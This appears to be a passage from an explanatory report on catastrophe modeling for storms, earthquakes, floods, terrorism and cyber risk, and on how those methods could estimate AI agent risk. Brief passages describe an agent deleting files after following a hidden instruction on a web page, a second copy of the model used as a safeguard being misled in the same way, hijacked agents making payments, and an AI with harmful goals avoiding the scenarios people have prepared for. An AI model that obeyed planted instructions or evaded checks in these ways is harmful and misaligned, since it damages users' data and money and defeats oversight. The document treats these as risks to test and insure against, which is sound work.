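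For strength, Lin and colleagues use two linked equations, one for wind speed v and one for moisture in the storm's core, m, which is 1 when the core is saturated. Leaving out the way a storm cools the sea beneath it, v changes at a rate proportional to:

(1 − γ) × V² × m³ − (1 − γm³) × v²

V is the potential intensity, expressed as a wind speed, and γ is a constant. The first term is the energy the storm takes from the sea, and the second is mostly friction. In a saturated core, m is 1 and the expression reduces to (1 − γ)(V² − v²), so the storm strengthens until its winds reach V. Wind shear lets dry air into the core and lowers m. When m is 0.8, m³ is 0.51, so the energy term falls by about half.

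These equations replace most of STORM's fitted coefficients, but the method still needs one number from the storm catalog. The equations determine what share of the seeds survive in each place, but not how many seeds to start with. In *Downscaling Hurricane Climatologies from Global Models and Re-analyses*, Emanuel, Sundararajan and Williams scale the seeding rate by a single constant, the same for every ocean and season, so that the global number of storms matches the observed number. The South Atlantic no longer has to be left out, and the 2008 simulations produced a cyclone there about once every seven years.

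This method ignores storm history and scatters seeds evenly, but real seeds are more common in some places than others. Many Atlantic hurricanes grow out of disturbances that drift off Africa, so the simulated ones tend to form too far west.

### The earthquake recipe

Earthquake modelers combine a statistical law with measurements of faults and shaking, using a method called probabilistic seismic hazard analysis that the engineer Allin Cornell published in 1968. Nobody can yet simulate an earthquake from the forces inside the Earth the way Emanuel simulates a storm from winds and sea temperatures.

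Modelers start with the places where earthquakes can occur. For a known fault, geologists measure its length and how fast its two sides move past each other. If the sides move 10 millimeters a year and each large earthquake releases 2 meters of movement, large earthquakes must occur about every 200 years to match that rate. Where no fault is known, modelers use the pattern of past small earthquakes.

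The rates of different sizes follow the Gutenberg–Richter law:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more. The constant a describes how active a region is, and b describes how quickly the numbers fall as magnitude rises. When b is 1, each increase of one in magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. The region in the previous section's example had 300 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in 60 years, or 5 a year, so a is about 5.7.

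| Magnitude at or above | Yearly rate if b = 1 | Return period (years) | Yearly rate if b = 0.9 | Return period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.079 | 13 |
| 8 | 0.005 | 200 | 0.010 | 100 |
| 9 | 0.0005 | 2,000 | 0.0013 | 800 |

Sixty years of records would probably contain no earthquake of magnitude 8, so the estimate for that row comes from smaller earthquakes and is sensitive to b. The standard error of b is roughly b divided by the square root of the number of earthquakes, or about 0.06 here. A b of 0.9 is therefore also consistent with the records, and it would double the estimated rate at magnitude 8.

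An earthquake's magnitude depends on how much of the fault breaks and how far it slips. Faults limit how large an earthquake can get, but the law does not, so modelers cut it off at a maximum magnitude. The choice of maximum can matter more than b. A maximum of 8.2, the figure used for Japan's Pacific coast before 2011, would change the last row from once in 2,000 years to never.

The remaining step is to estimate the shaking at a particular building. Equations fitted to recorded earthquakes give the typical shaking for a given magnitude, distance and soil type, and how widely actual shaking varies around it. To find how often shaking exceeds a given level, modelers multiply each possible earthquake's yearly rate by the chance that it would shake the site that hard, and add the results.

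Suppose a fault 20 kilometers from a building produces a magnitude 6 earthquake once every 50 years and a magnitude 7 earthquake once every 500. Typical shaking at the building is 0.15 g for the smaller earthquake and 0.3 g for the larger, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With realistic scatter around those values, the smaller earthquake has a 12.4% chance of exceeding 0.3 g and the larger has a 50% chance. The yearly rate of shaking above 0.3 g is therefore 0.02 × 0.124 + 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.0035, or once in about 290 years. The smaller earthquake accounts for 71% of that rate because it is ten times as common, so it produces unusually strong shaking more often than the larger earthquake occurs at all.

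The scatter usually follows a lognormal distribution, which also has no upper limit, so at long enough return periods the calculation gives shaking stronger than the ground could transmit. *The 2023 US 50-State National Seismic Hazard Model* (2023) is intended for return periods between about 475 and 10,000 years.

### Recombining familiar parts

The storm and earthquake methods work because rare events are made up of parts that are not rare. If the storms in the IBTrACS catalog last five days on average, their tracks contain about 100,000 three-hour steps, although consecutive steps are similar. Even if no major hurricane has hit a city, forecasters have watched many storms form, turn and strengthen in the surrounding region.

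Suppose, as a simplified case, that a storm causes a disaster in a city only if it forms in the right area (one storm in 5), turns toward the city (one in 10) and escapes strong wind shear (one in 20). All three occur together in one storm in 1,000. A catalog of 500 storms would more likely than not contain no such disaster, but it would contain about 100, 50 and 25 examples of the three conditions, enough for a rough estimate of how often each occurs.

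Multiplying the three chances is correct only if the parts are independent. If storms that turn toward the city usually meet strong shear, the true chance is much lower than one in 1,000.

Emanuel, Ravela and colleagues encountered this problem in Miami in *A Statistical Deterministic Approach to Hurricane Risk* (2006). Only 29 recorded storms with winds above 40 knots had passed within 100 kilometers of downtown, so they simulated 3,000 with each of two methods. One method drew a storm's path from the statistics of past paths and drew the wind shear separately. The other took both from the same simulated winds. Both methods produced realistic paths and shear, and similar overall frequencies of strong winds near Miami. But among the 30 worst storms, quite a few from the first method approached from west of south, while none from the second did. Emanuel and his co-authors think this is probably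 because winds that push a storm toward Miami from that direction also bring strong shear, which would weaken it. The first method had combined paths and shear that rarely occur together in nature, and a random sample of its storms did not reveal the error.

Verisk's 2026 update to its US hurricane model also produces storm paths from atmospheric and ocean conditions that are consistent with each other, according to the trade publication Artemis.

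Testers can also split an agent's failure into parts. For an agent to delete files because of a hidden instruction on a web page, it has to open the page, follow the instruction and have permission to delete, and any safeguard has to miss the deletion. Testers could observe each part many times in ordinary runs or cheap experiments. Permissions also limit the possible combinations, much as sea temperature limits a storm, since an agent that can only read files can't erase them. But permissions only work if the software that enforces them does, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Testers also have no equation that relates an agent's mistakes to each other, whereas a storm's path and shear are related because both depend on the winds. If the safeguard is a second copy of the same AI model, whatever misled the agent may mislead the safeguard too, and multiplying their separate failure rates would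 make the deletion look much rarer than it is.

### Event sets made with generative AI

Some modelers now train a neural network on weather data instead of writing rules for each step. Fathom, a flood modeling company that the reinsurer Swiss Re bought in 2023, uses diffusion models, the technology behind many AI image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that programmers have added to its training examples. It can then start from noise alone and produce a new example.

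In *Fast emulation of climate models for precipitation and flood impact modelling*, Marshall, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say that modelers need 50,000 or more years of simulated weather, which would take far too long to compute with a conventional climate model. They trained a diffusion model to imitate one such model over Europe. It generates each day's temperature, humidity, wind and pressure from the days before, on a grid with cells about 100 kilometers wide. In *Generating extreme floods using multi-millennial high-resolution simulations*, Addor, Hoch and colleagues (2026) describe the remaining steps. A second diffusion model refines the weather to a grid with cells about 10 kilometers wide, and a conventional river model based on physical processes calculates the flow of water. They tried the full sequence of models on the United Kingdom.

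Fathom (2026) announced in January that it and Swiss Re were building 50,000-year sets of flood events with AI-enhanced climate models. Verisk used to simulate extreme wind and rain in separate steps but now uses generative AI to simulate both at once, according to The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling*, which summarizes a Financial Times report.

These generators can also produce weather that looks realistic but breaks the laws of physics. "You can hallucinate some absolute slop using these techniques," Fathom's Oliver Wing told the Financial Times. PropertyCasualty360 reported that experts advised treating the output as informed guesses that people still need to check. Verisk lists "physics-based guardrails" and expert validation among its precautions in *AI in catastrophe modeling*.

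The Decoder reports that Fathom trained its model on roughly 1,000 years of climate simulations. A flood that occurs once in 500 years would appear about twice in those 1,000 years and about 100 times in 50,000 generated years. The longer set gives a much smoother estimate of how often such a flood occurs and many more versions of it to test against a portfolio of buildings, but it contains no new evidence about the climate. If the 1,000 years included four such floods by chance instead of two, the network may generate about 200 instead of 100. A flood that occurs once in 10,000 years would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in the training data, so the generated versions would depend on whether the network can extrapolate beyond that data.

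A generator can also inherit errors from the model it imitates. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, compared three AI climate models with the data used to train them. Those trained on a climate model with too many hot days also produced too many. All three lost most of the influence that wet or dry soil has on later rainfall. Zhang did not test Fathom's model, but this loss is worth checking for in any flood set, because long wet spells can cause severe floods.

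In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) use AI to search directly for extreme storms. They took Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and searched for small changes to its starting conditions that would make it turn west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The altered storm followed a path like Sandy's, and its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower. They found similar results for four other hurricanes. The procedure resembles Woo's downward counterfactuals, but uses a weather model instead of analysts' judgment to determine what is plausible. It doesn't estimate how often such a storm would occur, just as a successful red-team attack on an agent doesn't show how often the agent would fail.

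### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI model can produce storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather six hours at a time, on weather from 1979 to 2015. Some versions had all the data. For others, they removed every sample with a tropical storm of roughly Category 3 or above, which was about a quarter of the samples. A control version lost the same number of samples at random but kept all the strong storms, so that any difference could not be due to having less data. They trained each version five times.

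The versions then forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting conditions for each storm. In the weather data, Category 5 corresponded to a central pressure below 970 hectopascals.

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A quarter of samples at random, with strong storms kept | About the same |
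| Category 3–5 storms everywhere | Barely went below 980 hectopascals |
| Category 3–5 storms in the western Pacific only | Many went well below 970 there |
| Category 3–5 storms in the North Atlantic only | Many went well below 970 there |

When the version trained without strong storms started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all its forecasts showed a moderate storm instead of a Category 5. Yet it forecast ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks about as well as the full version, so standard accuracy scores did not reveal this failure. The training data still included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures, but those storms get their energy differently, and training on them did not help.

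The last two rows are more encouraging, because FourCastNet could forecast storms of a strength missing from its training data for one ocean if it had trained on similar storms in another. For 3 of 13 storms in the western Pacific, it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. But it could not extend the patterns it had learned to strengths missing from its training data altogether. STORM and Emanuel's method can, because their equations still apply to storms stronger than any on record.

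Sun and colleagues tested one model and one kind of weather, and they describe the consequences for AI-generated event sets as speculative. AI models may handle other extremes better. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) reports that 10,560 years of AI-generated weather included rainfall and temperatures beyond the range of the training data, though it calls for more work on whether such output is suitable for estimating extremes. Generating values beyond the record also doesn't show that they occur at the right rate.

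Newer models have improved on FourCastNet in some ways. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three of them on 178 cyclones. Google DeepMind's FGN predicted storm positions better than Europe's leading physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. FGN and GenCast, another DeepMind model, still underestimated peak winds. Chalumeau and colleagues did not withhold strong storms from training, so their results don't show whether the newer models could extrapolate where FourCastNet failed.

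Sun and colleagues consider one remedy promising, which is to generate very strong storms with physics-based models and add them to the training data. Testers who use a language model to write failure scenarios for agents have no equivalent of those physics-based models. If language models have the same weakness, they may be better at adapting a known failure to a new company or tool than at producing one worse than any in their training data. But the weather result may not apply to language models, because their training data includes fiction and speculation about disasters as well as records of real ones. Testers could check by training a small model only on mild incidents and comparing its worst scenarios with severe incidents left out of its training data.

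## Expert judgment: scenarios for events that have never happened

Storm modelers can recombine thousands of recorded steps because storms always obey the same physical laws. Terrorists and hackers leave a much thinner record, and they change their methods when defenses improve. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains that terrorism losses have to be modeled because insurers have so few past claims. Models of terrorism and cyberattacks are therefore the closest insurance equivalent of a model for AI agents, and experts estimate many of the event frequencies in them.

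### How modelers estimate the frequency of attacks

Modeling firms released their first terrorism models in 2002, the year after the September 11 attacks. AIR, one of these firms, asked former intelligence and counterterrorism officials which targets and weapons attackers would choose and how often they would strike. It used the Delphi method, in which each expert answers alone, reads an anonymous summary of the others' answers and reasons, and then revises their own answer. Anonymity makes it harder for the most senior person to set the group's answer.

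RMS, where Woo worked, relied more on reasoning about attackers' choices. Suppose attackers value a landmark at 100 and expect a 10% chance of success there, and value a train station at 40 and expect a 50% chance. The expected values are 10 and 20, so they choose the station. If guards cut the chance of success at the station to 20%, its expected value falls to 8 and the landmark becomes the better target, although security at the landmark has not changed.

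Woo also argued that large plots fail more often because more people can give them away. If each member has a 10% chance of leading the police to the group, a plot of 3 people stays secret 73% of the time, and a plot of 19 stays secret 14% of the time. This kind of reasoning gives relative frequencies, but the total number of attempts a year still has to come from intelligence reports and judgment.

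People who plant hidden instructions for AI agents also choose among targets, so one company's risk could rise when other companies improve their defenses. This reasoning doesn't apply when an agent deletes files by mistake, since nobody chose the target.

Cyber modelers can often find out which companies use a given email or cloud provider, and they know the terms of the insurance policies, but they have a much harder time estimating how often an attacker will disable the provider. The U.S. Treasury ran a commercial cyber model 10,000 times on a portfolio of about 298,000 policies, built from the data of 23 small insurers. In the scenario, attackers break into a leading email service, encrypt users' data and demand ransoms. The average annual loss was $20.5 million, about half of it from a single insurer. The modeled loss was $51.6 million at a return period of 20 years and more than $1.7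 billion at 1,000 years. Companies have used email for only a few decades, so the 1,000-year figure depends almost entirely on the modelers' assumptions.

Different modelers make different assumptions. In 2023 the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter compared leading vendors' cyber models and found that their estimates of the industry's one-in-200-year loss ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion. An insurer that held just enough capital for the lowest estimate would have less than half of what it would need for the highest.

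In June 2017 attackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under property policies, and its insurers refused to pay, citing the policies' exclusion for acts of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck. A model limited to cyber policies would have missed Merck's loss even if it had predicted the attack.

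On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No attacker caused the outage, so a model that included only attacks would have given it a rate of zero. After the event, Guy Carpenter estimated the insured loss at $300 million to $1 billion, and the modeling firm CyberCube estimated it at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Uncertainty about frequency can't explain the width of these ranges, because the event had already happened.

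### The Treasury's yearly attack scenario

Under a program that Congress created in 2002, the US government shares insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Treasury collects data from insurers each year, and since 2017 it has also described an imaginary attack to the larger ones and asked what it would cost them. The scenario is new every year (Federal Register, 2026). *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) reports that at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond and that the whole program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

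The scenario in the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) combines a physical attack on data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The form specifies the damage to buildings, the share of workers killed or injured, and how quickly cloud service returns (half after 36 hours, all after a week). Insurers leave out ransom payments, lawsuits and fines. All insurers start from the same facts, so their answers differ mainly because of their own policies and methods.

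The answers sum to about $14.6 billion, compared with $1.5 billion for the previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark. About $12.9 billion of the 2026 total comes from cyber policies. Captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves, would lose $38 million on property and injured workers but $4.7 billion on cyber policies. The exercise can reveal this kind of accumulation, where an insurer with no buildings near Ashburn could still have a large loss.

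The total may be too high for any single outage. Each insurer filling in the form must assume the failure of whichever cloud provider would cost it the most, and different insurers may choose different providers. In that case, the total combines several worst cases that would not occur together.

The scenario question also leaves out the likelihood of the attack, so the answers could fill the loss column of an event loss table but not the rate column. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, raises a different objection in a comment to the Treasury. It argues that terrorism is probably only a fraction of the risk that companies buy cyber insurance to cover. The program would not cover an accident like CrowdStrike's.

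### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar exercise for advanced AI and adds the missing probabilities. It divides possible catastrophes into three classes: those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. Writing scenarios moves events from the third class to the second, so analysts can estimate their rates and losses before they occur.

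The mathematics is a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process. The total loss up to time t is:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to that time. It follows the same Poisson distribution that STORM uses for yearly storm counts, with an average rate of λ a year. Each Z is the loss from one catastrophe, drawn independently from a distribution with mean ξ and standard deviation σ. Over one year:

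average loss = λ × ξ

variance of the loss = λ × (σ² + ξ²)

Suppose one kind of catastrophe has a yearly rate λ of 0.05 and costs either $100 million or $300 million, with equal probability. Then the mean loss per event, ξ, is 200 and its standard deviation, σ, is 100, in millions of dollars. The average yearly loss is 0.05 × 200 = 10, and its variance is 0.05 × (10,000 + 40,000) = 2,500. The standard deviation of the yearly loss is therefore 50, five times the average. There is a 61% chance that ten years of records would contain no such event, in which case an analyst who relied on them alone would estimate λ as zero.

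Carpenter and colleagues supplement history with repeated rounds of the following steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed scenario, with actors, actions and a sequence of events that ends in a large loss.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimates the scenario's probability and cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for events that have actually happened.
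4. The agency combines the estimates for observed and imagined events and publishes them with the scenario.
5. The agency writes another scenario.

The combined figure is the average annual loss from all observed and imagined risks. The agency treats several scenarios about the same risk as repeated estimates of it and averages them. The example below uses invented numbers, with losses in millions of dollars.

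| Risk | Class | True yearly rate | Average loss | Rate × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a customer's data | Observed | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| An agent corrupts software that many companies install | Imagined | 0.01 | 300 | 3 |
| Hijacked agents make payments at many banks | Imagined | 0.002 | 1,000 | 2 |
| A failure that nobody has thought of | Unimagined | 0.001 | 4,000 | 4 |

The true average loss is 10 a year. Historical data alone give an estimate of 1, and adding the imagined risks raises it to 6. Analysts who don't write scenarios may still notice some of these risks, so Carpenter and colleagues give them a probability π of noticing each one. These analysts' estimate is then lower than the combined estimate by (1 − π) × λ × ξ for each imagined risk. If π is 0.2, the difference is 0.8 × 5 = 4, and their estimate is 2. These analysts also understate how much losses vary from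 year to year. The advantage of writing scenarios is greatest at first and shrinks if other analysts get better at noticing risks.

Both estimates miss the last row, and the procedure doesn't measure how many scenarios remain unimagined. Carpenter and colleagues recommend writing more scenarios as long as the expected benefit of another round exceeds its cost, but that benefit depends on what nobody has thought of yet. If several teams worked independently and their lists mostly overlapped, another similar team would probably add little, though people with different experience might still add a lot.

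The mathematical result also assumes much of what a skeptic would question. It measures the shortfall against the underwriters' own estimates and assumes that their errors in estimating losses average out to zero. In the example, suppose the underwriters put the two imagined risks at 12 a year instead of the true 5. Their total for the risks that people know about would be 7 too high, whereas an estimate from history alone would be 5 too low, so writing scenarios would have made the estimate worse.

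Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters partly to prevent such overestimates. Someone who has spent weeks on a frightening story may come to believe it, but an underwriter can give it a rate close to zero. In Woo's downward counterfactuals, the analysts who propose a worse outcome also judge whether it is plausible. Separation helps only if the underwriters know something the writers don't. If both groups are too anxious, inflated estimates could lead a regulator to ban or delay AI without good reason. Carpenter and colleagues find that this is more likely in the early rounds.

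They also favor detailed scenarios, which make losses easier to estimate and show where someone could have intervened. But detail can distort estimates of probability. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people gave a higher probability to a California earthquake that causes a deadly flood than to an equally deadly flood anywhere in North America from any cause. The second event includes the first, so it can't be less likely. An underwriter who reads a vivid account of an agent's failure could make the same mistake. It would be safer to estimate the loss from the full story and the rate from a short description of the whole class of events.

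The model treats catastrophes as independent. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks often come in clusters, for example after someone discovers a new software flaw, and that one disaster can cause another. They also suggest keeping some scenarios secret, because an AI system with harmful goals, unlike a storm, might avoid the actions that people have imagined and prepared for. Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

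*Dark Speculation* is theoretical and reports no trial with underwriters. The Treasury's exercise comes closest to such a trial, but it has tested only the half of the procedure that estimates losses. In their 2026 essay, Carpenter and colleagues propose a yearly government exercise for AI disasters and say that existing AI war games still lack regular loss estimates from insurers.

### Scenarios and risk estimates for AI

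*AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, presents CyberCube's first attempt to organize such events. The company's cyber catalog describes each event by its attacker, method, affected shared technology and resulting losses. The three researchers found that AI didn't fit this structure because it can cause harm while working as designed, without an attacker, so they sorted AI losses into six families.

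| Family | What goes wrong | An example they give |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The AI's design creates legal liability | Authors' lawsuit against Anthropic over pirated books, settled for $1.5 billion |
| Output generation failure | A person acts on bad information from an AI | Invented citations in a Deloitte report for the Australian government |
| Automated decision failure | The AI itself takes a harmful action | The Hugging Face breach |
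| Physical perils | A bad decision injures people or damages property | A fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot |
| Adversarial exploitation | Criminals use or manipulate AI | A video call with faked colleagues that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25.6 million |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | A model or service that many companies use fails or disappears | The US government's forced shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 |

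The families help an insurer identify which of its policies might have to pay out. They are far from an event set, because Laux and colleagues don't assign them rates or losses. Most of the examples also involve harm to one company or a few people rather than accumulation risk. However, the last family consists mostly of events that affect many customers at once, and Laux and colleagues say that some attacks in the fifth, such as an AI-enabled computer worm, could also spread widely.

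Trout and colleagues also want modelers to estimate losses for each scenario. Their list includes the probable maximum loss, the losses at return periods of 100 or 250 years, and how one failure would spread to others. They also suggest that the Treasury add AI to its terrorism exercise. Insurers could use the loss estimates to judge whether they could afford to cover an event. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance market's capacity.

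The history of cyber insurance gives some reason to think this could work. Zhu (2026) points out in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that insurers used scenarios and catastrophe models to build that market before they had much claims data, and expects them to do the same for agents. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, and companies are adopting AI much faster than that.

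Another line of work starts from AI test results. In a 2025 pilot study by SaferAI, a French non-profit, experts used scores on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, to estimate the probability of harm. SaferAI's later report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), contains nine models of cyberattacks. Experts in a Delphi study, and language models playing the part of experts, estimated how an AI with a given score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. The researchers then combined the estimates by simulation.

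In an invented example, 100 groups each make 5 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is 100 × 5 × 0.02 × $1 million = $10 million a year. Experts judge that an AI that solves harder tasks would raise the number of attempts to 8 and the success rate to 3%, which would increase the expected damage to $24 million a year. Experts still have to judge how the AI's measured test score relates to damage. Breaking that judgment into parts at least lets other experts dispute one number at a time and replace it when better data are available.

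SaferAI's models concern people who misuse AI. To adapt the approach to an agent's own failures, testers would ask experts how the agent's failure rate in a stress test relates to its failure rate in ordinary work. This relationship depends on the reference distribution, which a company can partly measure from its own logs.

### Are the numbers only guesses?

An underwriter who gives an imagined event a yearly rate of 0.002 may have no better reason for that number than for 0.02. Writing it in a table makes it look like a measurement. Whether to trust it depends on how well calibrated experts are, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated expert gives ranges meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time, about nine in ten of them do.

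Most experts do poorly by this standard. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in which researchers ask each expert questions from the same field whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn, then give more weight to the experts who answer well. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 such studies in 2018 and found that roughly seven in ten of the 320 experts failed a standard statistical test of calibration. Weighted combinations of their answers did much better. This supports using expert panels if researchers first score the members rather than relying on reputation alone.

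In a more favorable example, Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers rated accident risk with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, despite having little data. They credit this partly to engineers who inspected the plants. An underwriter who reads a description of an AI agent knows far less about it than those insurers knew about machines they could examine and whose physics they understood.

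Forecasts about AI itself have a worse record. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with AI experts and "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.1%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. The institute later checked their shorter-term forecasts. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given an 8.6% chance of this happening by 2025, and the superforecasters had given 2.3%.

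A 2025 study by the same institute shows how such errors affect risk estimates. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts expected AI to reach this level after 2030, but testing showed that an existing model already had. By the experts' own reasoning, anyone who had used 0.3% as the current risk would have underestimated it by a factor of five.

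These results are a strong argument against setting insurance prices from a single expert estimate. They matter less for choosing what to test. Suppose experts put the yearly rate of the hijacked bank payments in the earlier example between 0.0002 and 0.02. At $1,000 million per event, the average annual loss is between $0.2 million and $20 million, which is too wide a range for setting a premium. But the upper end exceeds every other risk in the table, so the scenario belongs near the top of a tester's list.

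Testers can also score their experts more easily than terrorism modelers can. They could ask each expert for a range for how many times an agent will follow a hidden instruction in 1,000 trial runs, then do the runs and check the answers within a day. With a few dozen such questions, they could identify the experts whose ranges are too narrow. Good scores on common failures would not prove that an expert can estimate rare ones, but there is little reason to trust an expert on rare failures who does badly on common ones.

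## Back-tests and audits: how event sets are checked

An event set is harder to score than an expert's estimates of trial runs, because its most important rows describe events that may not happen for centuries. Modelers use four kinds of check, and a model can pass several and still be badly wrong about rare events.

| Check | What modelers compare | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
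| Record comparison | Simulated events with recorded ones | Faults in the simulation, such as storms that move too fast | Errors in the record, and events too rare to appear in it |
| Component test | One part, such as the wind field or damage curve, with measurements | Wrong formulas in that part | Wrong yearly rates |
| Claims comparison | Modeled losses with insurers' payments after past events | Losses that are consistently too high or too low | Errors that cancel, such as winds that are too strong and a damage curve that is too mild |
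| Back-test | The model's estimates with events that modelers did not use to build it | Overfitting, and wrong rates for fairly common events | Wrong rates for events too rare to occur during the test |

### How STORM compares with its own input

The validation of the cyclone model STORM is an example of a record comparison. Bloemendaal and colleagues drew 1,000 samples of 38 years each, the length of the storm record, from the simulated storms and compared their averages with the recorded ones. They did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, because STORM's storms come from the same records. Instead, they accepted a simulated average if it was within one standard deviation of the recorded average. These are the results for the North Atlantic:

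| Characteristic | Recorded average | Standard deviation of the records | STORM average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storms per year | 10.8 | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| Peak wind (meters per second) | 34.8 | 13.4 | 34.7 |
| Lowest pressure (hectopascals) | 977.0 | 25.3 | 972.7 |
| Landfalls per year | 8.2 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Distance from center to strongest winds (kilometers) | 69.7 | 41.4 | 50.3 |

All five pass, but the test is lenient because it uses the standard deviation, which measures how much single years or storms vary, instead of the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in their average. STORM could have produced only 2.6 landfalls a year and still passed. If years are independent, the standard error of a 38-year average is 5.6 / √38, or about 0.9, so STORM's figure is 2.4 standard errors too low. Worldwide, STORM produces 32.2 landfalls a year, almost five standard errors below the recorded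 38.6. An insurer that used STORM without correcting for this would probably underestimate how often storms make landfall.

The comparison revealed that STORM makes North Atlantic storms 28% too small. Some oceans had few size measurements, so Bloemendaal and colleagues pooled measurements from all over the world, and real North Atlantic storms are larger than most.

In *Assessment of synthetic tropical cyclones in the North Atlantic Basin*, Romero, Appendini and colleagues compared STORM and several other sets of simulated storms with 942 storms recorded from 1950 to 2023. No set was best on every measure. The strongest recorded wind was 85 meters per second, while the strongest simulated wind ranged from 78 to 117 across the sets. A set with many thousands of storms should include some stronger than any of the 942, so the highest figure is not necessarily an error. Comparison with the record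 can't show how much stronger those storms should be.

### Florida's audit of hurricane models

Florida has probably the strictest public audit of catastrophe models. Its legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew. Home insurers that use a model to justify their rates must use one that the Commission has accepted, and they may not adjust it. The Commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) sets out the current rules. Companies had until November 1, 2026, to apply for review under them, and site visits begin in January 2027.

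The Commission has 12 seats, but 5 were vacant in November 2025, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems. A separate Professional Team of 11 specialists does most of the detailed work. Some of its members visit the modeling company, read its code and data, and supervise a live run of the model. The live run makes it harder for a company to retune its model just to do well in the audit.

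Several of the Commission's standards cover the model's statistics. The simulated storms must agree with the historical record, and the company must justify any differences. For example, hurricane counts can be compared with Florida's 125-year record, which includes 75 hurricanes that came ashore, or 0.6 a year. A Poisson distribution with that average predicts about 15 years with two or more, but the record has 20. The company must also simulate enough years that the standard error from random sampling is below 2.5% of the estimated loss in each county.

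To test components, reviewers compare the model's winds with measurements from four very different hurricanes: Charley, Wilma, Irma and Michael. The company first has to adjust the measurements to a common height, averaging time and terrain type. In claims comparisons, the model has to reproduce past losses without bias for more than two insurers, including the state-backed Citizens Property Insurance Corporation. These comparisons break losses down by features such as construction type or county, which helps reveal errors that cancel in the total.

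Companies also have to show which inputs affect losses most. They vary all the inputs at once, because changing one at a time would miss interactions. In the standard exercise, they run 100 random combinations of inputs for each of three hurricane categories and calculate the damage to identical $100,000 houses at 682 points in southern Florida. In a 2001 demonstration by members of the team, the distance from a storm's center to its strongest winds accounted for about 17% of the uncertainty in losses for a Category 1 hurricane and 89% for a Category 5. Other models may give different results, but this suggests that STORM's error in storm size could greatly affect loss estimates.

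The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on Verisk's hurricane model shows what the process catches. Five reviewers examined the model over five days in March and April 2025, under the previous version of the standards. The Commission had already told Verisk to supply missing analyses of losses from Irma and Michael. Verisk had also used the wrong set of historical storms to fill in four forms, including two that compare modeled losses with historical ones. It submitted corrected forms four days before the visit. The reviewers asked to look more closely at how the model calculates winds near the ground. The code matched Verisk's description, but they asked Verisk to explain the method to the Commission in a closed session.

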